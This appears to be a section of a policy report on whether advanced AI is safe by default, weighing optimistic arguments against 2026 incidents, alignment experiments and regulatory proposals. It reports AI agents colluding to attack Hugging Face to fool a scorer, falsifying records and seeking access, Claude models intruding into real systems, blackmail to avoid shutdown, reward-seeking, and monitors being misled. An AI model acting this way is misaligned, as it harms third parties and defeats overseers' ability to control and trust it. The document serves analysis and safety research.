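In Wentworth's example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but no part of it would represent "tree". Real networks cannot track every molecule, so they need summaries. A good summary of an object keeps the information that is relevant far away from the object and drops the rest, such as the exact position of each cell in a tree. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. Many kinds of network have a single neuron or other simple pattern that responds to trees, although nobody designed them that way,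 which suggests that different systems form the same summaries.

He thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He therefore gave a 70 percent chance that networks that learn by prediction will form a simple internal representation of human values.

An AI that can represent human values may still not act on them. Developers train it on feedback, which only roughly reflects what people want, since a reviewer may approve an answer because it looks good. Wentworth hoped that if the feedback is noisy, the network might do best by using the model of human values it already has, and never learn how the reviewers actually behave. The feedback would have to be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal how developers collected it. He warned that no such middle ground may exist, and gave this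 step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the earlier one succeeds.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7 to 14 percent, which Wentworth rounded to about 10 percent. He halved this estimate for the long run, because an AI that happened to be aligned would also have to align its successors. If the method did work, it would work very well, because the AI would pursue roughly the right values and errors would not grow from one generation to the next. But developers could not be sure it had worked, because this route includes no way to detect the failure Wentworth most expected, a system that only appeared to do what people wanted.

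Later evidence has probably made the step about learning values more likely. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside current models, although they are more likely to notice those than unfamiliar ones. He adds that this is an important difference from evolution, MIRI's favourite comparison. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it.

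The step from having a concept to caring about it is still the hard one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, a safety researcher, suggested that more capable AI would become easier to understand because it would use more of the concepts that people use, and that researchers might even find a neuron that detects deception. Someone in the discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* objected that an honest AI would also have the concept of deception, because it is useful, so finding it would not show whether the AI meant to deceive anyone.

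Wentworth's route also fits the second sense of "benign by default", because researchers would have to try different kinds of feedback and keep those that seemed to work. His estimate covers only this route, and others might work if this one fails. Even so, a 10 percent chance gives a government very little to rely on.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Wentworth's argument requires an AI to want roughly what people want, but Carlsmith thinks an AI could be safe with much less. He accepts that small flaws in an AI's goals could be disastrous if it set out to reshape the whole future, but he does not think developers should build such an AI. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions and refuses what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. That AI could be safe even if its motives were quite strange.

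He compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers do not recognise cats the way people do, and they can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no human. They still label most ordinary pictures correctly, including many unlike those in their training. Producing the most catlike image possible would be a harder test, because any flaw in what the classifier has learned about cats would affect the image. Refusing to go rogue is more like labelling pictures, since the AI only has to recognise a bad option and reject it.

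Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. MIRI would regard the difference as dangerous. Carlsmith replies that it matters only if it leads the AI to seize power in a situation it will actually face. Two honest people may disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both with money.

This works less well when an AI has a difficult long-term goal, because the goal gives it a reason to look for gaps in its rules. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying. Developers would also have to give the rules the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will break them when the stakes are high, and if they are too strong, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what AI systems can do as well as what they want, so that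 an AI can never take over easily.

Much of his hope rests on AI of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe. If a few copies of a model went rogue in odd situations, people could use all the others against them. This is close to the most modest sense of "benign by default", in which AI sometimes fails but people can manage the harm. It assumes that the copies will not fail together, but they share the same training. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that over 90 percent of the agents on a shared message board at the time took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

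Carlsmith wrote his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI with strange motives and superhuman intelligence to turn down power. He thinks anyone forced to rely on this should move to a safer arrangement as soon as possible. His argument counts against MIRI's near-certainty of disaster, but it does not show that AI will be safe by default.

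### Fixing faults as they appear

Nicholas Decker, who writes a blog on economics, argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026) that we can rely on ordinary engineering to align AI. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a plan to pause AI at a high level of ability and use it to study alignment before going further. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have made flying safer without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They find a particular fault, such as metal fatigue in an engine, introduce inspections to catch it, and move on to the next. They also test new designs, build in backups and watch for anything unusual. Decker expects AI developers to do the same, and doubts that anyone can learn much about aligning a system that does not yet exist.

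He also thinks that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one". Developers train AI to do what they want, and he sees no difference in kind between teaching it to write a program and teaching it not to kill everyone. A reader of his post points out that when an AI behaves well after training, its developers cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. This hardly matters with a program, which either runs or doesn't, but it matters much more with an AI that may be waiting for a chance to seize power.

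Decker proposes dealing with hidden motives by having AI systems watch one another. He compares this to a dictatorship, which can last without reading its citizens' minds, and suggests it would last even longer if it could. The reader replies that researchers cannot yet read an AI's motives with any confidence, and that the monitoring AI may be less capable than the one it watches.

Alexander answers Decker with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow, dim demons put him to work. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, give each one enormous strength, and let them into the realm from which the demons draw their power. When Decker asks how they will stop the copies from revolting, the demons are not worried, because beating him has always worked. Alexander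 asks Decker, and anyone else with a reason to think alignment is easy, whether this method would work on them.

The story shows why success with a weaker agent may be poor evidence about a stronger one, which can obey for as long as obeying serves its goals. But the story also tilts the case in Alexander's favor. Decker already wanted his freedom when the demons caught him, whereas an AI gets its motives from training, so developers have far more influence over what it wants than the demons had over what Decker wanted.

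Alexander replies that developers do not know what their corrections teach. A child who is punished for stealing biscuits may come to believe that stealing is wrong, become afraid of the parents, or learn to steal when nobody is looking. If developers reward an AI for success and penalise only the cheating they catch, the easiest thing for it to learn is to avoid being caught. He thinks AI belongs somewhere between aeroplanes and people. Last summer OpenAI's agents tried to work together to deceive their automated scorer, which aeroplanes do not do. In a footnote he concedes that this kind of cheating does not seem to spread readily to other situations. His argument therefore shows that correcting an AI can go wrong in a way that correcting an aeroplane cannot, but it does not show how often this will happen.

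Aviation is also an odd example of safety by default, because Decker's own illustration is a mandatory inspection, and aircraft makers and airlines work under national laws and international standards. Their safety record shows what engineers can achieve under rules that bind everyone, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without those rules. The record also depends on learning from accidents that the rest of the world survived. The analogy fits the claim that people can manage AI's failures, provided that the failures stay small enough to learn from. It supports the second sense only if AI companies, without similar rules, would take as much care as aircraft makers do.

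Although Decker is optimistic about alignment, he is pessimistic about the people who will give AI its instructions. He expects that if AI destroys or enslaves humanity, it will do so on human orders. He opposes a treaty partly because he thinks it would let less careful companies catch up.

### What safety researchers meant by "default"

Long before Decker wrote, several safety researchers also trusted that faults in AI would be fixed. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively hopeful about advanced AI: Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. Asya Bergal's *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) reports that all five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. Shah was hopeful mainly because he thought developers would then find problems early and fix them. He expected an AI with twice human ability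 to come before one with three times human ability, and AI to fail in survivable ways before it could fail in fatal ones. He thought extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had first caught a less capable system deceiving people.

Bergal contrasted this with MIRI's view that progress may be sudden and that developers will patch the symptoms and release the system again. Shah pointed to the large amount of research that followed when people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. This is evidence that researchers respond to a visible problem, but not that companies would withdraw a profitable product, which they might have to do if the problem were loss of control. Bergal noticed that many of the reasons for optimism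 were similarly about how people would respond to problems, and that economists or sociologists might be better able to judge them than safety researchers.

The estimates look very different, but they also measure different things:

| Who | Estimate | What the estimate is of | Effort it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | About 90% | AI does not cause human extinction by working against people | AI researchers correct safety problems, without extra help from people who work on AI for the sake of the far future |
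| Gleave, 2019 | 20–30% | Researchers almost certainly solve AI safety by default | They are not completely careless |
| Wentworth, 2020 | About 10% | AI ends up with roughly human values by the route he describes | Researchers try many methods and keep what works |

Shah's figure is the easiest to misread. Bergal introduced it as the chance that AI would be safe "without additional intervention", but Shah later explained in the discussion that he had considered only AI whose aims conflict with people's, not dangers such as misuse. He added that on another day he might have said 80 or 95 percent. Even taken at face value, his figure leaves about a 10 percent chance of extinction.

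In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave estimated a 60 to 70 percent chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts. He hoped more work would lower this to 30 to 40 percent, or at best 10 to 20 percent. He also compared AI with aviation, but drew the opposite conclusion. Aeronautical engineers have very high safety standards, yet their early systems still have accidents. He thought AI researchers seemed more interested in flashy results and would not put the same effort into reliability without strong outside pressure. Christiano, though more hopeful than MIRI, also thought that AI posed a large risk and that safety research was worth doing.

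These researchers were mostly defending the second sense of "benign by default", and some of them doubted that the usual effort would be enough. They also spoke before today's language models existed, so their forecasts of how people would behave have probably held up better than their forecasts of the technology. Shah and Christiano said they might change their minds after seeing how the relevant institutions handled safety problems. Gleave said he would worry more if he saw more of an arms race, for instance between the United States and China. His confidence depended on developers having the time and incentive to fix the problems they found, which a race would take away.

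## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Developers now have the capable systems that the researchers interviewed in 2019 could only forecast, and can train them to behave well in many situations. But in 2026, some of the most capable systems broke into real organisations' computers while doing hacking exercises that their developers had set.

### What instructions and training can do

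In an early test, Apollo Research had a language model trade shares for an imaginary company. One colleague told the model about a coming merger and warned it about insider trading, and another told it that everyone was counting on it. The model bought the shares and then covered up what it had done. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had guessed what its managers wanted. He points out that the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0 percent when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will ignore its users, but a model that breaks the law whenever its instructions encourage it to would also be useful to criminals.

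Training can also make a model more honest. Garriga-Alonso describes a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built a detector that recognises lies from a model's internal activity and used it to reward the model for honesty. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. The model could have learned to fool the detector instead, especially as the researchers did not update it during training, but the detector kept working. It might not work as well on a more capable model.

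Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI chose not to misbehave lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also gave ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples to about 1 percent.

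Training the model to advise people produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data. In the training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. In the test, the model faced the dilemma itself and could act on its decision, so the training had carried over to a new kind of situation. The model also did better on a broader automated audit.

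Training on close copies of the test did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can stop a test from detecting a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The text about AI in a model's training data also affects its behaviour. Further training on stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues suspect self-fulfilling misalignment, in which the model drew on science fiction about AI where its safety training had gaps. Their results support the view that models can learn good norms from human text, but also suggest that developers have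 to correct some of what models learn from it.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on examples of good behaviour alone is often not enough. Their impression is that training works best when it also teaches the principles behind the behaviour.

Progress in training has reassured some researchers. Before the attack on Hugging Face, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

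### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an AI agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to keep them offline and isolated from each other. The fullest independent account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

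They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in order to cheat in the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents given such tasks soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving them. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

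OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared. They could have handed in their flags and passed.

The agents often recognised that they were out of bounds, and METR found none that thought the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be manipulation. But such concerns rarely stopped the agents. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

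The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise, but many responded by trying to hide how they had cheated. Garriga-Alonso's conclusion from the insider-trading test, that a model stops misbehaving once it knows what it is not supposed to do, therefore did not hold here. METR reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found falsified records of an agent's actions in at least 96, although all the cases it found were small trials.

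These figures show how quickly bad behaviour can spread, but not how often an agent with an impossible task would cheat, because they cover only the agents that found the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, and the first agent treated the message as permission.

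METR's account has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says this did not affect its main conclusions except where noted.

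### Other incidents

The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a model given an impossible task tried to get into the institute's own testing system from an outside service, but did no damage.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

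The three incidents that Anthropic has studied closely differ in how far the model responded to evidence that it was doing harm:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often.
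- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It kept asserting that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Only unmistakable proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the rest of the exercise were much more likely to recognise that the system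 was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. It also found that newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the 30 percent figure may overstate what they would do on the real internet.

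### Where the cheating comes from

The Hugging Face attack counts more heavily against alignment training if the models had received a lot of it. About 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that has had alignment training. The other 95 percent or so ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR understands that this model was not "helpful-only" (trained to assist but not to refuse) and that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Alexander infers that it had received ordinary alignment training. He may be right, but METR's statement excludes only those two possibilities, and OpenAI removed other details about the model's training.

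OpenAI has explained what went wrong in training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes this happened because models trained to work in teams applied that skill in situations where it was unwanted. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The bias did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined, and more alignment training reduced it.

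One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches models to aim for whatever their grader (the program that scores their answers) rewards. This is difficult to detect, because a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to do the job properly, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model different beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

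They used versions of OpenAI's older o3 model from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version therefore responded much more strongly to the grader's apparent preferences. The tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose on average across 14 programming tests, though not equally in all of them. Training a different OpenAI model to cheat also increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

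Even before it read any invented documents, the late version of o3 broke its promise in about 87 percent of cases. This is evidence against the strongest form of "benign by default", which holds that AI is safe with no special effort, because this model had read a lot of human text and still put the task ahead of its promise. The rates do not describe the AI that companies sell, which has had safety training. But the 9 percent is also worrying, because a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

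The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed a similar preoccupation, and spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist.

### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The most systematic attempt to grade the experimental evidence is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026), which reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. For each study, three reviewers independently judged whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

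The reviewers classed a study as "speculative" if it had a serious failing on any of these points. A study with mostly moderate weaknesses counted as "weak" evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly good marks counted as grounds for "high" plausibility or implausibility. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property into an overall grade.

| Property | What it means | Grade | Main reason |
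|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but in artificial situations |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score in an unintended way | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a different goal from the intended one | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
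| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or change | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without help | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |

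"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the property but has significant flaws. It does not mean "unlikely", and it is not an estimate of the probability of losing control. Uuk and colleagues gave no property a "high" grade, mainly because no study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. For the most dangerous abilities, such evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly, since nobody should release an AI system to test whether it can spread.

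The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and leaves out gradual loss of control. It grades each property separately, although the danger may come from several acting together. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and the reviewers admit that they chose studies partly for their influence, a method that favours alarming results. Both facts might have led the reviewers to overstate the evidence, but the grades they gave are modest.

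The incidents of 2026 provide some of the real-world evidence that the review found missing. They strengthen the evidence for reward hacking and agency, because hundreds of agents divided up the work and spent days pursuing a way to cheat. The evidence for strategic deception is mixed. The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer and sometimes gave malicious uploads innocent descriptions, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid being detected by people.

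The incidents do little to settle whether current AI systems have situational awareness. The agents in ExploitGym were wrong about their scorer, and Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation when it was not. But Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised experiments about graders as tests and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating only to pass a test, which is different from planning to take power. Alexander, who thinks the attack is a serious warning, notes that the agents never discussed moving themselves to unmonitored computers or deceiving people on a large scale.

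Even so, this limited goal led many of them to seek more power. Of the 100 agents that METR studied, 66 showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details, and OpenAI describes some that stopped their own tasks to collect whatever access might help the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It supports the claim that an AI system can seek power without any desire to rule, but not the claim that it will seek enough to disempower humanity.

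Several of the agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their run, usually after deciding that they could no longer pass, and one called the sacrifice "rational". This is evidence against AI systems already having a general drive to stay alive, but it is consistent with Bostrom's argument that they would value survival as a means to their goals. An agent whose goal had no end date would have more reason to avoid shutdown.

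Alexander says the agents would have needed three things for something closer to a takeover: a longer task, such as earning money for someone indefinitely; a better understanding that people would stop them if they found out; and greater ability. A user could set such a task with a single instruction, and developers are already working on making agents more capable. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody knows how to measure that distance, so the percentage is her judgement about the trend. She also forecasts that agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company within six months, which is easier to check.

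Good behaviour today is also limited evidence about stronger systems, because a model that would seize power if it could may act just like one that never would. Garriga-Alonso replies that a plot would show in a model's written reasoning, and the Hugging Face transcripts partly support this. The agents discussed their cheating openly, and METR's summary of their motives includes no larger plan. This is real evidence about those models, and better evidence than their answers to questions about ethics.

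Monitoring will be less useful if people can no longer trust what models write. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute examined how oversight might deteriorate. It later reported, in December 2026, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

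Bad behaviour in current systems does not prove that stronger ones will be worse, either. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. OpenAI has since found that its models can be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. Its monitoring system was not running on these tests, but would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

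A falling rate of misbehaviour does not always mean less danger, because a stronger system can do more damage each time it fails. The drop from 80 to 30 percent in Anthropic's simulation would be cancelled out if each failure did about 2.7 times as much harm. The number of agents matters too. If each of 50,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving, about five would still be expected to do so, and it took only one agent to start the message board that 1,200 eventually used.

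## Could companies and national governments manage the harms on their own?

Cars and medicines harm many people every year, and countries deal with this mainly through national laws, courts and insurance. Some people expect AI to follow the same pattern. They accept that it will cause harm, perhaps a great deal, but think companies and governments can contain the harm without common international rules.

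### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and they expect the three to move at different speeds. A laboratory might find a better way to train models within months. A company then has to turn the resulting model into, say, a product for hospitals, and the hospitals have to test it, pay for it and change how their staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades,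 which would give courts, regulators and employers time to notice problems and adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting against catastrophe through resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal gang or an AI system carried it out, so the backups are worth having however AI develops. But a strict limit on AI is justified only if the danger is real. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because its drawbacks would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A law that let only a few approved companies build advanced AI could well add to that inequality.

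Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in most workplaces, but it protects us less from dangers that can arise without customers adopting AI. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. AI companies can also adopt their own models much faster than a hospital could. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

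Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they see as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. Catastrophes are usually unlikely outcomes, so someone could accept their forecast as the best single guess and still want protection in case it is wrong. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea, and say they do not know what will follow the advanced but controllable AI they describe. Resilience is a sensible response to that uncertainty if enough of society survives the shock to recover.

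### Liability and insurance

Courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI companies to remain liable whenever they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey every law on AI. But he does not think liability can ensure safety on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because what is best for a company differs from what is best for everyone else.

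The mismatch arises partly because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention would be worth to the world. Liability also works only if there are still courts and victims after the catastrophe.

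Insurance can help with smaller accidents. An insurer that expects to pay for deleted databases or bad medical advice will charge careless companies more, and may insist on inspecting them. Insurance is much less useful against a catastrophe, because insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened. One enormous claim could also bankrupt the insurer.

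### National testing and licensing

A government can require developers to pass tests before they release a model, or to get a licence before they train one. The United States has a voluntary form of testing. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how industry objections delayed it. In September a coalition of campaigners complained that the government had not published the rules for these reviews and called for a public framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good without one.

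Some people who take the danger seriously still doubt that governments can write useful rules. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) wrote in February that there were no safety or security standards for frontier models, so everyone was relying mainly on faith in the companies. He still opposed imposing standards at that point, because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. At the cautious end of his forecast, automated research would produce noticeably better models every month or two, so a law that took two years to pass would be at least a dozen models out of date. This is a strong argument against writing detailed tests into law, but a weaker one against a general duty to show that a model is under control.

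Tests before release also miss what happens inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a government that examined only finished products would not have seen it until it was over. Requiring a licence to train models could address this, but a national requirement would be hard to enforce against a developer that neither works nor sells in the country.

### AI for defence

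Governments and companies can also use AI against the dangers it creates. Trump's June order encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An electricity company could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers get the same model.

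The AI researcher Boaz Barak hopes to extend this idea to loss of control. He wants people to use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones can't endanger the world. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not expect this to work on the present path. It would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

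Defence works best where repairs are quick. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Defenders also need AI they can trust. A monitoring system that learned in training to produce whatever its grader rated highly could have the same faults as the systems it monitors.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Since September, Amodei has argued that better safeguards are not enough and that developers must also slow down. He gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with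 a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because he thought researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

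His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of these agreements could break competition law, so the companies would need help from governments.
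3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for American legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
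2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
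5. **Pacing.** The law would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

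These reasons limit how far the United States could slow down on its own. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up the whole lead. The export controls he wants might widen that lead by slowing China down. If they don't, his plan depends on the global step, which has the least support from the American government.

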